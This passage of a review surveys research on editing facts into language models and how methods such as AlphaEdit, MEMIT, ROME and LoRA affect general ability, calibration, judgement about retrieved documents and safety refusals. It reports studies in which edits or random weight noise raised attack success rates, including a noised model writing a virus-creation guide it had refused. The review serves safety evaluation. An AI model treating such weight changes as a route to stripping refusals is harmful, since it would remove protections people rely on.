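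5. Form the projection matrix P = ÛÛᵀ and multiply every weight change by it. If the discarded directions contain all of K₀, then ΔPK₀ = 0, so the layer's output for every sampled fact stays the same.

The editor no longer needs a term for old associations and can look for the Δ that minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

K₁ and V₁ are the keys and target values of the new facts, and Kₚ holds the keys of facts edited in earlier updates. The first term makes the new edits work, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects earlier edits. With R = V₁ − WK₁, the solution is

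ΔP = R K₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

This differs from MEMIT's formula mainly in P, which takes one extra line of code. In their comparison, Fang and colleagues also give MEMIT a term for earlier edits, which its original formula lacks.

Projection can weaken an edit. In the earlier example, the edit has the key (1, 0) and must change the output by r, and the only protected key is (0.6, 0.8). The only direction at right angles to the protected key is (0.8, −0.6). Projecting the simplest update, r(1, 0), onto that direction gives r(0.64, −0.48), which leaves the protected output unchanged but makes only 64 percent of the intended change. AlphaEdit therefore solves for the best update within the allowed direction, which is r(1, −0.75) if we ignore the penalty on size.

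The edit works and the protected output does not change, but the update is √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25 times as large as r(1, 0). An unprotected input with the key (0.8, −0.6) changes by 1.25r, compared with 0.8r under the simpler update. The required update grows quickly as the edited and protected keys become more alike. With a protected key of (0.96, 0.28), it would be about 3.6 times as large as r(1, 0).

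*FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that the guarantee also requires an exact null space. In practice the null space is estimated from a finite sample, so edits still slightly affect what the method is meant to preserve.

### What AlphaEdit preserves

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to each of three models, 100 at a time. On Llama3-8B with CounterFact, edit success was 98.9 percent with AlphaEdit and 65.7 percent with MEMIT. The gap was much smaller on GPT-J, where AlphaEdit reached 99.8 percent and MEMIT 98.6 percent, so AlphaEdit's advantage depends heavily on the model.

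AlphaEdit also preserved Llama3-8B's general ability. After 3,000 edits, the model kept its original performance on six language tasks, including MMLU. With the other methods tested, scores were close to zero after 2,000 edits. Adding AlphaEdit's projection to three of these methods (MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT) improved the edited models' general ability by an average of 42.65 percent.

However, AlphaEdit still changed many facts about neighbouring subjects, and specificity on CounterFact fell from 89.5 to 67.9 percent on Llama3-8B. The guarantee covers only keys in the sample, which may not include the neighbours of an edited subject. Fang and colleagues also checked that the model's internal states kept their original distribution, but they used 1,000 factual prompts, so the states could still have shifted on harmful requests.

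Suresh and Hariharan repeated the main experiment and matched the reported edit success to within two percentage points, but they could not reproduce the reported quality of the models' writing. Replacing faulty text-generation code fixed part of the problem, but the edited models still wrote incoherently. The researchers could not tell whether the remaining fault lay in the code or in the editing. I think the code is more likely, because models that Wang and colleagues edited with AlphaEdit could write clear, organised answers to harmful questions.

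### Results by method

The TruthfulQA scores in the table come from Li and colleagues, the attack success rates (ASR) from Wang and colleagues, and the XSTest scores from Suresh and Hariharan. Higher scores are better on TruthfulQA and XSTest, while a lower ASR is safer. The safety scores are comparable only within the same test.

| Method | Model | Edits | Safety test | Safety before | Safety after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
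|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KN | Llama2-7B | 10 | TruthfulQA | 0.2521 | 0.2350 | 0.4587 | 0 |
| KN | Mistral-7B | 10 | TruthfulQA | 0.2815 | 0.2889 | 0.6233 | 0.6234 |
| KN | Mistral-7B | 50 | TruthfulQA | 0.2815 | 0.2558 | 0.6233 | 0 |
| ROME | Llama2-7B | 100 | TruthfulQA | 0.2521 | 0.2729 | 0.4587 | 0.0007 |
| GRACE | Llama2-7B | 100 | none | – | – | 0.4587 | 0 |
| MEMIT | Llama2-7B | 100 | TruthfulQA | 0.2521 | 0.1922 | 0.4587 | 0.4428 |
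| PMET | Mistral-7B | 20 | TruthfulQA | 0.2815 | 0.2740 | 0.6233 | 0 |
| PMET | Llama2-7B | 1,000 | TruthfulQA | 0.2521 | 0.2362 | 0.4587 | 0.4572 |
| MEND | Llama2-7B | 1,000 | TruthfulQA | 0.2521 | 0.2485 | 0.4587 | 0.4571 |
| MEND | Llama2-7B-chat | 1,000 | TruthfulQA | 0.3023 | 0.2950 | 0.4516 | 0.4728 |
| MEMIT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,000 | ASR | 12.3% | 12.4% | not reported | 0.57 |
| NSE | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,000 | ASR | 12.3% | 13.0% | not reported | 0.57 |
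| AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,000 | ASR | 12.3% | 14.0% | not reported | 0.57 |
| AlphaEdit | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1,000 | ASR | 9.7% | 9.6% | not reported | 0.47 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama3-8B | 10,000 | XSTest (F1) | 0.84 | 0.33 | about 0.6 | about 0.1 |

I doubt the table's result for MEND, which looks like the best method because it left both safety and general ability almost unchanged after 1,000 edits. Fang and colleagues found that after 2,000 ZsRE edits with MEND, Llama3-8B gave the new answer only 0.9 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent before any editing. *VLKEB* (2024), a benchmark for editing models that take images as well as text, reports that MEND made three such models produce invalid numbers after roughly 14, 20 and 50 edits.

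*VLKEB* also gives a good reason to expect this. MEND's auxiliary networks learn to predict weight changes for the original model. Each edit moves the model's weights further from the original ones, so the networks' predictions get worse.

Li and colleagues set out to measure general ability, not edit success. If their MEND edits had almost no effect, or if the software restored the original weights between edits, the scores in the table would look the same. A method that changes nothing also leaves safety training intact, so safety scores are of little use without a measure of edit success on the same model.

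PMET's results raise the same doubt. PMET left Llama2-7B's MMLU score intact after 1,000 edits but brought Mistral-7B's to zero after 20 and GPT2-XL's to zero after 50. MEMIT, by contrast, left GPT2-XL's score unchanged after 1,000 edits but destroyed Llama2-7B by 500. Which method does less damage therefore depends on the model, although GPT2-XL is weak evidence because it scored below chance even before editing.

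PMET's safety scores are even less reliable. Some appear to be copied from ROME's, both for Llama2-7B and for the base version of Mistral-7B, where the two methods have identical scores at 50 and 100 edits. At 500 and 1,000 edits, where there are no ROME scores to copy, PMET's TruthfulQA scores for Llama2-7B are about what a model producing gibberish would get, which is hard to reconcile with the edited model's intact MMLU score.

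The GRACE scores can't be direct measurements, so GRACE's collapse may not be real. A collapse would be surprising, because GRACE leaves the original weights alone. Li and colleagues list 1,319 questions for GSM8K and give GRACE a score of 0.1048 after 10 edits, but 138 correct answers would give 0.1046 and 139 would give 0.1054. The CommonsenseQA scores have the same problem. GRACE's scores also differ from ROME's by exact hundredths in nearly every cell, such as 0.0300 on MMLU and 0.0400 on GSM8K after 10 edits. The MEND scores I checked against the question counts are all possible. I would disregard the GRACE results until someone repeats the experiment.

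The evidence of severe damage is therefore clearest for KN, though it damaged some models faster than others. After 10 edits, the base version of Mistral-7B kept its MMLU score and lost about five points on GSM8K and four on CommonsenseQA, while the instruction-tuned version scored zero on all four general tests.

### Bias and misinformation after biographical edits

*Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2024), an earlier comparison of editing methods, looked at a different kind of harm. It tested whether editing a fact about a real person, such as their gender, citizenship or field of work, also changed the model's answers about other facts on that person. The table shows how often GPT-J ranked the correct answer first, before and after editing with fine-tuning, MEND and MEMIT.

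| Fact edited | Fact tested | Unedited | Fine-tuning | MEND | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Field of work | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Place of birth | Field of work | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Citizenship | Field of work | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Field of work | Citizenship | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

When MEND was used to change a person's gender, the model lost nearly all of its accuracy on field of work, even though such an edit should not affect whether, for example, it links a physicist with physics. Fine-tuning did the least damage, possibly because it changed little. In a spot check, its edits often failed to show up in the model's writing.

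The model mattered as much as the editing method. When Halevy and colleagues used MEMIT to edit facts about people's gender, accuracy on facts about field of work fell by 6 percentage points in Llama2-7B-chat and by 33 in the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B.

They also asked three people to compare passages that GPT-J wrote about 252 subjects before and after MEMIT edits. A positive score meant that a flaw was more present after the edit. Sexism scores averaged +0.509 after gender edits. After citizenship edits, scores averaged +0.172 for xenophobia and +0.059 for racism. In one case, the edited model called the physicist Arthur Schawlow "a female cat".

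Most of the gender edits changed men to women, and GPT-J might have written equally sexist passages about women before any edit. The comparison therefore can't separate damage caused by editing from prejudice the model already had. Comparing the edited model's passages with the unedited model's descriptions of real women would help to distinguish them.

Halevy and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and MEND are more prone to spreading errors to other facts, while MEMIT produces more harmful text. Their conclusion about MEMIT is weak because the human raters saw only its output. MEND's edits often made the model write incoherently, which conflicts with the nearly perfect results Li and colleagues reported for MEND. The passages all describe the edited person, and GPT-J had no safety training for the edits to weaken, so Halevy and colleagues' study is better evidence about bias than about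 refusals.

### Why the rankings conflict

AlphaEdit is among the best methods for preserving general ability, yet it produced the largest rise in ASR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 8.7 points after 2,000 edits. Both could be true if protecting the sampled facts shifts AlphaEdit's changes into directions that refusals rely on.

After 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit wasn't consistently the worst method on safety, though it should have been if that were the whole explanation. It had the highest ASR of the three methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CounterFact facts, but the lowest on the same model with ZsRE facts and on the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with CounterFact facts. All of these differences could be due to chance, so they are very weak evidence for ranking the methods on safety at 1,000 edits. The evidence against AlphaEdit comes from measurements at higher edit counts, which were single runs on two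 models.

Studies also get very different results from nominally the same method. Fang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to a version of Llama-3-8B. In the first study, edit success was 65.7 percent and specificity was 51.6 percent. In the second, they were 99.3 and 76.7 percent. AlphaEdit had better specificity than MEMIT in the first study (67.9 percent) but worse in the second (60.6 percent).

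The disagreement could come from differences in the exact version of the model, the number of facts in each update or the weight given to old associations. Until the cause is known, MEMIT's small effect on attack success rate is hard to rely on, because MEMIT might break another user's model after the same number of edits.

A method can also fail because of how a model is built. Suresh and Hariharan made 2,000 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit to several newer models. Edit success was 99.8 percent on Qwen2.5-3B, but 48.9 percent on Phi3-3.8B and 45.3 percent on Gemma2-2B. After ZsRE edits, Phi3 and Gemma2 almost never gave the new answer.

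They suggest that Phi3 fails because it merges weight matrices that the method requires to be separate. Gemma2 rescales the output of each feed-forward block, so changing the weights doesn't produce the change in output that AlphaEdit calculated. Both explanations are plausible but untested. If they are correct, good results on Llama don't guarantee good results on a newly released model.

The damage also depends on which facts are edited. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 0.47 on MMLU with CounterFact facts and 0.65 with ZsRE facts. A few bad edits can be enough to make a model collapse, so *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) compared 107 especially hard CounterFact edits with 107 ordinary ones. According to *Rebuilding ROME*, a disabling edit makes the model collapse wherever it comes in the sequence.

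Later edits can weaken earlier ones. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) made sequences of edits with ROME, MEMIT and PMET, repeating each configuration 30 times. The first edit held up much worse when the last edit was about the same subject than when it was about a different one. Editing several facts about each company could therefore work less well than editing the same number of facts, each about a different company.

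Making all the edits in one batch would remove the effect of order. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that batch editing still works after 10,000 edits, while the best sequential methods fall far behind. It also proposes a sequential algorithm that at every step produces exactly the same model as a single batch of all the edits so far. This supports the optimistic view because it suggests much of the damage comes from how people apply edits rather than from the number of facts. Wang and colleagues tested only sequential editing, so their results don't show whether a large batch would also do less harm to refusals.

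### High edit success can hide a shared weakness

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that good editing scores don't show that a model has learned the fact. They tested nine leading methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If they are right, a method's editing scores are not a good enough reason to choose it.

In one of their examples, an editor changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model correctly completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it also completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods failed this kind of test on all four datasets. They also did much worse when the model had to judge whether the new fact was true or false.

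Liu and colleagues then edited the models with negated statements, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". The models still tended to answer "English" to both versions of the question. They argue that the edit ties the end of the subject's name to the new object and makes little use of the words in between. They compare this to an adversarial attack, which finds a small change that forces a particular output regardless of meaning.

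This is good evidence that the edits are shallow, though even unedited language models often handle negation badly. The true-or-false test is less open to that objection. Neither test measures safety directly, but if an edit responds to a name and ignores the rest of the sentence, it will also take effect when the name appears in a harmful request. Safety tests should therefore include some harmful requests that mention edited subjects. Standard lists of harmful questions mention few of the landmarks or athletes in CounterFact, so they would mostly miss this problem.

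### How many edits people need

How many edits a method must handle safely depends on the use. *WikiBigEdit* (2025), a benchmark built from real changes to the Wikidata knowledge base, describes earlier sets of about 20,000 real-world edits as too small to study editing at the scale needed in practice. Even 20,000 is more than five times the largest number of edits after which Wang and colleagues measured ASR.

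Zhang and colleagues report that REVIVE, their constraint on the strongest weight directions, substantially preserves general ability in runs of up to 20,000 edits. This is encouraging, but general ability does not reliably predict refusal behavior. Llama3-8B's XSTest score fell sharply after about 5,000 edits with AlphaEdit.

A company might only want to correct a few dozen wrong answers before its next model is ready, rather than keep up with Wikidata. For that use, the optimistic view seems about right, provided the company picks a method that works on its model and tests refusals afterwards. If it keeps the original weights, it can also avoid long sequences of edits by applying its whole list to those weights in one batch each time the list grows.

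There is no good evidence that any method that changes the weights is safe for tens of thousands of edits. An external memory avoids accumulated weight changes, but it has other drawbacks. SERAC answers questions about edited facts with a second model, which needs its own safety training. Li and colleagues also note that SERAC and GRACE don't work with standard software for running models quickly. Without that software, running MMLU on Llama2-7B took 840 minutes instead of 103.

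## Whether confidence and judgement fail while accuracy holds

An edited model might keep its scores on knowledge tests but become worse at judging how reliable its answers are, or which of two sources to believe. If so, a general breakdown in ability can't fully explain the effects of editing. Two teams have looked for this kind of damage in a model's confidence about edited facts, and Anand looked for it in how a model handles facts that nobody edited. None of them tested refusals, but Anand used controls that the safety studies lack.

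### How to measure calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80 percent, about 80 percent should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

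ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90 percent confident in 60 of its answers and gets 48 of them right (80 percent), a gap of 10 points. It is 50 percent confident in the other 40 and gets 26 right (65 percent), a gap of 15 points. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12.

The miscalibration score (MCS) uses the signed difference conf(b) − acc(b), so a positive score means overconfidence and a negative score means underconfidence. In the example, the two groups' differences cancel, so the MCS is zero even though neither group is well calibrated.

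A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without being accurate. A model that guesses at random among four options and gives each a probability of 25 percent has an ECE of about zero, because it is right about 25 percent of the time.

### Underconfidence about edited facts

In *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) edited ten open models with ROME, MEND and IKE. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt without changing the model's weights. One edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria. They scored the unedited model on the old answer and the edited model on the new one, using both the exact prompt from the edit and a reworded version.

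The table shows some of the results for ROME with reworded prompts. The facts come from a set of false edits based on Wikidata.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | MCS before | MCS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-chat | 0.216 | 0.403 | 0.107 | 0.066 | +0.104 | +0.030 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.205 | 0.642 | 0.051 | 0.089 | +0.038 | −0.086 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.125 | 0.673 | 0.038 | 0.157 | −0.031 | −0.157 |
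| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.206 | 0.439 | 0.065 | 0.041 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.000 | 0.590 | 0.132 | 0.085 | +0.132 | −0.081 |

ROME lowered the MCS of all ten models, but it raised the ECE of only six. Most of the other four were overconfident before editing, so a shift towards underconfidence brought them closer to neutral. Hasegawa and colleagues point out that training on human feedback tends to make models overconfident, which partly cancels the effect of editing.

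Some of this shift comes from the comparison itself. The MCS equals average confidence minus accuracy, and confidence can't be negative, so Llama3.2-3B, with an accuracy of 0.125 before editing, couldn't have scored below −0.125 then. After editing, it scored −0.157. The unedited Qwen models got no answers right, probably because of a formatting problem, so they could only appear overconfident. A fairer test would compare edited facts with facts that the unedited model knows roughly as well.

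Changes to the weights also can't be the only cause, because IKE, which leaves the weights unchanged, produced the same shift in nine of the ten models. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that editing methods may stop once the new answer is sufficiently more likely than the alternatives, even if its probability is still too low.

This seems to conflict with *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025), which found that models gave facts edited with AlphaEdit an average probability of 98 to 99 percent. The wording of the prompt probably explains the difference. Hasegawa and colleagues' figures imply that Llama3-8B-Instruct, after ROME edits, gave its answers an average probability of about 93 percent with the exact prompt and only 56 percent with a reworded one.

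An edited model can be far too confident in the new answer when asked related questions. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) tested GPT-J on questions that mentioned the edited subject but had a different correct answer. Editing with ROME raised the average probability of the edited answer from 0.27 percent to 41.03 percent. Edited models are therefore underconfident only when the new answer is correct.

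Later edits also lower a model's confidence in earlier ones. Reddy and Kuo (2025), in *CaseEdit*, used AlphaEdit to teach Llama 3.2 3B unusual facts about household objects, such as that a butter knife is for tightening screws. As they made more unrelated edits, up to 200, the probability of the new answer gradually fell, though not enough to undo the edit.

*One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026) presents SoftEdit, a method that tries to set the right level of confidence during the edit. SoftEdit takes several plausible answers and their likelihoods from user feedback and edits the model towards that distribution instead of towards a single answer.

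### Instability after a single edit

In *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied surface compliance, looked at what a model writes after a single edit. In one case they used AlphaEdit to make a model answer "Yes" when asked whether the basketball player Klay Thompson had ever changed teams. The edited model wrote "Yes, that's correct" but then wrote that Thompson had spent his whole career with the Golden State Warriors. The edit counted as a success because the standard score covered only the start of the answer.

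To measure this kind of instability, they wrote six paraphrases of each question, sampled five answers to each paraphrase, and converted every answer into a vector that represents its meaning. Their uncertainty score, U, is the mean of how far apart the answers to the same paraphrase are and how far the average answer moves from one paraphrase to another. They report the relative growth in U, (U_after − U_before) / U_before.

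Uncertainty grew by 12 to 87 percent across all combinations of model, editing method and dataset. On Llama3-8B with ZsRE facts, it grew by 44 percent with ROME, 42 percent with MEMIT, 31 percent with AlphaEdit and 40 percent with IKE. IKE leaves the model's weights unchanged, so here too the effect does not depend on changing them.

Much of this growth could come from edits that fail when a question is reworded. If a model gives the new answer to three paraphrases and the old answer to the other three, its answers will be far apart on average even if the edit damaged nothing else.

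The instructions could also have exaggerated the growth in uncertainty on Llama3, because Gu and colleagues told that model to say "I don't know" when it was unsure. Repeating "I don't know" counts as almost perfectly certain on this measure, so teaching the model an answer would raise its measured uncertainty. That might explain why ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit raised uncertainty about recent events by 49 to 58 percent on Llama3, but by only 12 to 22 percent on the other models.

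Gu and colleagues checked the measure against human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5, of answers to 20 main questions and related ones. They conclude that quality falls more when uncertainty grows more. But ROME raised uncertainty more than MEMIT did (54 percent against 43) and lowered average ratings less (0.60 against 0.68). They also did not test whether random changes to the weights would raise uncertainty by as much, so the results don't show that editing causes a special kind of instability.

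### Judging evidence about facts that nobody edited

Many deployed models use a retriever, which finds documents and adds them to the prompt. When a document contradicts what the model remembers, the model has to choose between them. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) tested whether models still recall edited facts after distracting text. After 1,000 edits to Llama3, performance fell by 38.2 percent when the preceding text contained the original answer. Conversely, Anand asked whether editing a thousand facts changes how a model weighs evidence about other facts.

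Anand edited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with CounterFact facts, then tested it on 174 facts about subjects that did not appear in the edits. The unedited model knew all 174 with confidence. For each fact, Anand wrote four passages:

- one that agreed with the model's memory
- one that gave a different answer and presented it as a genuine update
- one that gave the same different answer as a plain, false claim
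- one that backed this answer with unsupported authority

The model does not write a response. Anand compares the probabilities of the two candidate answers, given the question q and the passage c:

M(q, c) = log P(alternative | q, c) − log P(remembered | q, c)

Suppose a model's stored answer is that a museum is in Vienna, and a passage places it in Prague. If the model gives Prague a probability of 0.08 and Vienna 0.02, M is log(0.08/0.02) = log 4, or about 1.4, and the model favours the passage's answer. If the probabilities are reversed, M is about −1.4 and the model favours its stored answer. The further M is from zero, the more strongly the model favours one answer over the other.

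An average of M can hide large changes. In a pilot with 1,000 LoRA edits, the average shift was −2.70 and the median −6.06, because scores rose for some facts and fell for others. The clearest change was that the scores for different facts became more alike, with their standard deviation falling from 12.08 to 5.56.

Bunching is harmful only if firmness no longer indicates which of the model's decisions are likely to be wrong. Anand tests this by ranking decisions from most to least firm and calculating the error rate as less firm decisions are added. The area under the resulting risk-coverage curve (AURC) is low if the mistakes come last in the ranking.

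A model that makes four decisions and gets one wrong has an accuracy of 75 percent, whichever decision is wrong. If the mistake is its least firm decision, the error rates after one, two, three and four answers, starting with the firmest, are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and their average, the AURC, is 0.06. If the mistake is its firmest decision, the rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.52. Only in the first case could the model avoid its mistake by declining to answer when unsure. Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the ranking and the AURC unchanged, so editing raises the AURC only if it changes the ranking or which decisions are right.

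One weakness is that the three conflicting passages differ only in how they present the same answer, so Anand's wording partly determines what counts as good judgement. It may be reasonable for a model to believe a plain statement in a retrieved document, since most such statements are true.

### The effect of 1,000 edits

Anand used MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two LoRA settings, gentle and aggressive. The noise control made random changes to the same layers, equal in size to the edits. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The ECE figures are for MMLU questions.

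| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | ECE | Spread of scores (unedited = 1) | Rise in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 0.2962 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Noise of equal size | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.3129 | 0.978 | 0.0054 |
| Gentle LoRA | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.2987 | 0.640 | 0.1067 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.3106 | 0.622 | 0.1024 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 0.6100 | 39.23 | 0.2662 | 0.460 | 0.1241 |
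| AlphaEdit | 0.2750 | 30.70 | 0.2734 | 0.534 | 0.1636 |

Gentle LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged but raised the AURC by 0.107, about twenty times as much as the noise did. After editing, the error rate on the quarter of decisions that the model made most firmly rose from 21.7 to 34.2 percent, roughly three times the rise across all decisions.

An ordinary calibration test would have missed this, since gentle LoRA barely changed the expected calibration error (ECE). The AlphaEdit model had a lower ECE than the unedited model, even though its accuracy on MMLU was close to chance.

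Gentle LoRA mostly made the model more likely to stick to its remembered answers, while MEMIT made it slightly more likely to accept what it read in a passage. Both methods made it worse at judging when to rely on memory and when to rely on the passage.

Random noise of the same size as an edit is a weak control, because it does little harm and the edit could do more general damage. Anand therefore increased the noise in five steps to measure how judgement worsens as general damage grows. The strongest noise cut MMLU to 0.3725 and raised perplexity to 25.97, but raised the AURC by only 0.088. MEMIT did much less general damage by both measures, yet raised the AURC by 0.102. The kind of general damage that noise causes therefore doesn't explain MEMIT's effect.

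MEMIT is better evidence than gentle LoRA, which Anand treats as the clearest case. Gentle LoRA almost tripled the model's perplexity, to slightly above that of the noisiest model. When the models are compared by perplexity, noise could account for about four fifths of gentle LoRA's effect on the AURC.

The unchanged MMLU score is also less precise than it looks at four decimal places. Every MMLU score in the study is a multiple of 1/400, so the test probably had 400 questions, and each model would then have answered 251 correctly. The sampling error on each score is about 4.7 points either way.

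MEMIT was also compared with noise that left the model with an MMLU score of 0.565, a little worse than MEMIT's 0.605. On the plain false claims, the spread of scores was 0.366 lower with MEMIT than with the noise (95 percent confidence interval 0.276 to 0.452), so the loss of distinctions between facts appears to come from editing. The noise did reproduce most of MEMIT's median shift towards believing passages, which means a general readiness to follow the text may just be a symptom of damage.

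MEMIT's effect also depends on changing several layers together. It altered five matrices, and applying any one change alone left the spread within 3 percent of normal. Removing any one change from the full set undid only about half of the effect. A safety study that tested layers one at a time could miss this kind of damage.

### How general the effect is

The effect of gentle LoRA persisted when Anand reworded the questions, used ZsRE facts, or excluded every relation that appeared in the edits. AURC rose by 0.074 to 0.135, compared with at most 0.006 for the noise control. The ZsRE test had only 66 facts, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

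On Mistral-7B-Instruct, gentle LoRA raised the AURC by 0.090, 0.149 and 0.047 in three runs that made the same 1,000 edits in different orders. The increase varied less for MEMIT on Qwen, at 0.102 and 0.107 in two orders. Anand lists only one order for gentle LoRA on Qwen, so the headline figure of 0.107 might also change with a different order.

Another control tested whether the content of the edits mattered by pairing each question with the answer to a different question. After 100 edits, this shuffled training reduced the spread of scores about as much as aggressive LoRA did, so Anand treated the aggressive LoRA result as an artefact of fine-tuning and left it out of the main results. After 1,000 edits, the shuffled answers damaged the model too badly for the control to work, so the study can't show whether 1,000 true edits would harm judgement less than 1,000 false ones.

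### Accuracy with retrieved documents

Anand also tested written answers. For each fact, a retriever searched a collection that held a correct document, an outdated one, a misleading one and 600 unrelated ones. The search ran only once per fact, so every version of the model read the same three retrieved documents.

Accuracy fell from 0.592 in the unedited model to 0.471 with gentle LoRA and 0.454 with MEMIT. These figures are consistent with 103, 82 and 79 correct answers on the same 174 facts. MEMIT's drop of 24 answers is unlikely to be chance, since it is 2.6 standard errors even if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. AlphaEdit's model got only 5 right.

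Every question came with all three competing documents, so such conflicts were more common in the test than they would be for a deployed model. Anand reports no retrieval score for a model with random noise, so this result is weaker evidence about the cause than the AURC results are. The result does confirm that the harm extends to written answers.

According to Anand, the AURC correctly ranks five versions of the model by retrieval accuracy. In the figures above, though, gentle LoRA had a larger rise in AURC than MEMIT but slightly better accuracy. The accuracy difference was only three answers, which is too small to matter. Predicting which individual answers would fail worked moderately well for gentle LoRA and hardly better than chance for MEMIT.

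### Collapse under published settings

Anand ran five combinations of model and method with published settings. After 1,000 edits, three of them had fallen to about chance on MMLU, although edit success stayed at 1.00. The three were MEMIT on Mistral (0.2425), aggressive LoRA on Mistral (0.2125) and AlphaEdit on Qwen (0.2750). MEMIT and aggressive LoRA did not fall to chance on Qwen.

To save time, Anand used 20,000 text samples instead of the published 100,000 to estimate the statistics that MEMIT and AlphaEdit use to protect existing knowledge. This may have made collapse more likely, although MEMIT did not cause collapse in Qwen with the same smaller sample.

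Collapse also depended on how Anand applied the edits. With the edits in three different orders, the AlphaEdit model scored 0.2750, 0.2450 and 0.5175 on MMLU. It scored 0.5750 in the runs labelled as using batches of 200 and 0.2275 in those labelled as using batches of 50. A single run can therefore make the same method look either destructive or fairly safe.

Other studies also found that AlphaEdit's protection depends on the model and on the sample used for its statistics. In *Moir* (2026), AlphaEdit with the usual Wikipedia statistics reduced Qwen3's arithmetic and programming scores to nearly zero, while Llama3 and OLMo2 remained stable. Statistics from a different sample kept Qwen3 near its original scores. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured how much AlphaEdit disturbed the knowledge it was supposed to protect in Llama3-8B. The disturbance grew with the number of edits and was often larger than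 with MEMIT.

### Applying the same controls to refusals

Anand's results are evidence that editing does more than wear down a model's general ability, but they don't show that it damages refusals the way it damages judgement. Choosing between two sources and declining a harmful request may depend on different features of the model. MEMIT clearly harmed judgement in Anand's tests but had little effect on attack success rates in Wang and colleagues' tests.

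No published study appears to have compared refusals in edited models with refusals in models damaged by matched noise. In the closest work, *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the weights of four unedited chat models and gave them 80 harmful requests. Each model kept refusing until the noise reached a certain strength, and then its attack success rate rose steeply. Peng and colleagues call the safe region around the original weights a safety basin. General ability, measured on three MMLU subjects in one model, changed more gradually.

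In one example, researchers added noise a quarter as large as each layer's weights to Llama2-7B-chat. The altered model correctly added up a company's spending, but it also began writing a guide to creating computer viruses, a request the original model had refused. When the researchers reversed the direction of the noise, the model refused the virus request but got the sum wrong.

Random noise can therefore remove refusals from a model that still writes fluently. This counts against the simple breakdown view, since refusals and general ability did not fall together. It also means that a rise in attack success rate with a steady MMLU score does not prove that edits disturb safety features in particular. The edits might have pushed the model out of its safety basin, as any large enough change would.

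The noise results don't transfer directly to editing, because Peng and colleagues changed every layer, while an edit changes a few matrices. Their main measure also counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, including the gibberish the models produced under the strongest noise. However, a check with a safety classifier found a similar basin.

Both halves of the missing experiment are feasible. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) already measured attack success rates under random noise in fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Anand edited. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) controlled for content by comparing harmless fine-tuning data that weakened safety with matched data from the same source that left the model's harmfulness score almost unchanged.

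An experiment on edited models could work as follows:

1. Make up to 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, using several sets of facts in several orders.
2. Add noise of equal size to the same matrices in fresh copies of the model, then strengthen it until general ability is clearly worse than in the edited models.
3. Give every model the same harmful and harmless requests, and sort the answers into refusals, useful answers and nonsense.
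4. Compare the attack success rates of edited and noisy models at the same MMLU score, and again at the same perplexity.

If the edited models were no less safe than noisy models with the same general ability, general damage would be enough to explain the loss of refusals. If they were less safe, editing would be weakening safety in a way that noise does not, and repeating the test with true and false edits would help show whether the edits' content is responsible. A test of 700 harmful requests, with a margin of error of 3.6 points, should detect a rise like AlphaEdit's 8.7 points. For a rise as small as MEMIT's 2.6 points, researchers would need about 2,300 requests to reduce the margin to 2 points.

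## Constraints meant to keep edits from harming safety

Most constraints on editing are designed to preserve facts or general ability, and if they protect refusals at all, they do so incidentally. SAME, a method by Wang and colleagues, appears to be the only one designed to keep a model refusing harmful requests while it learns harmless facts.

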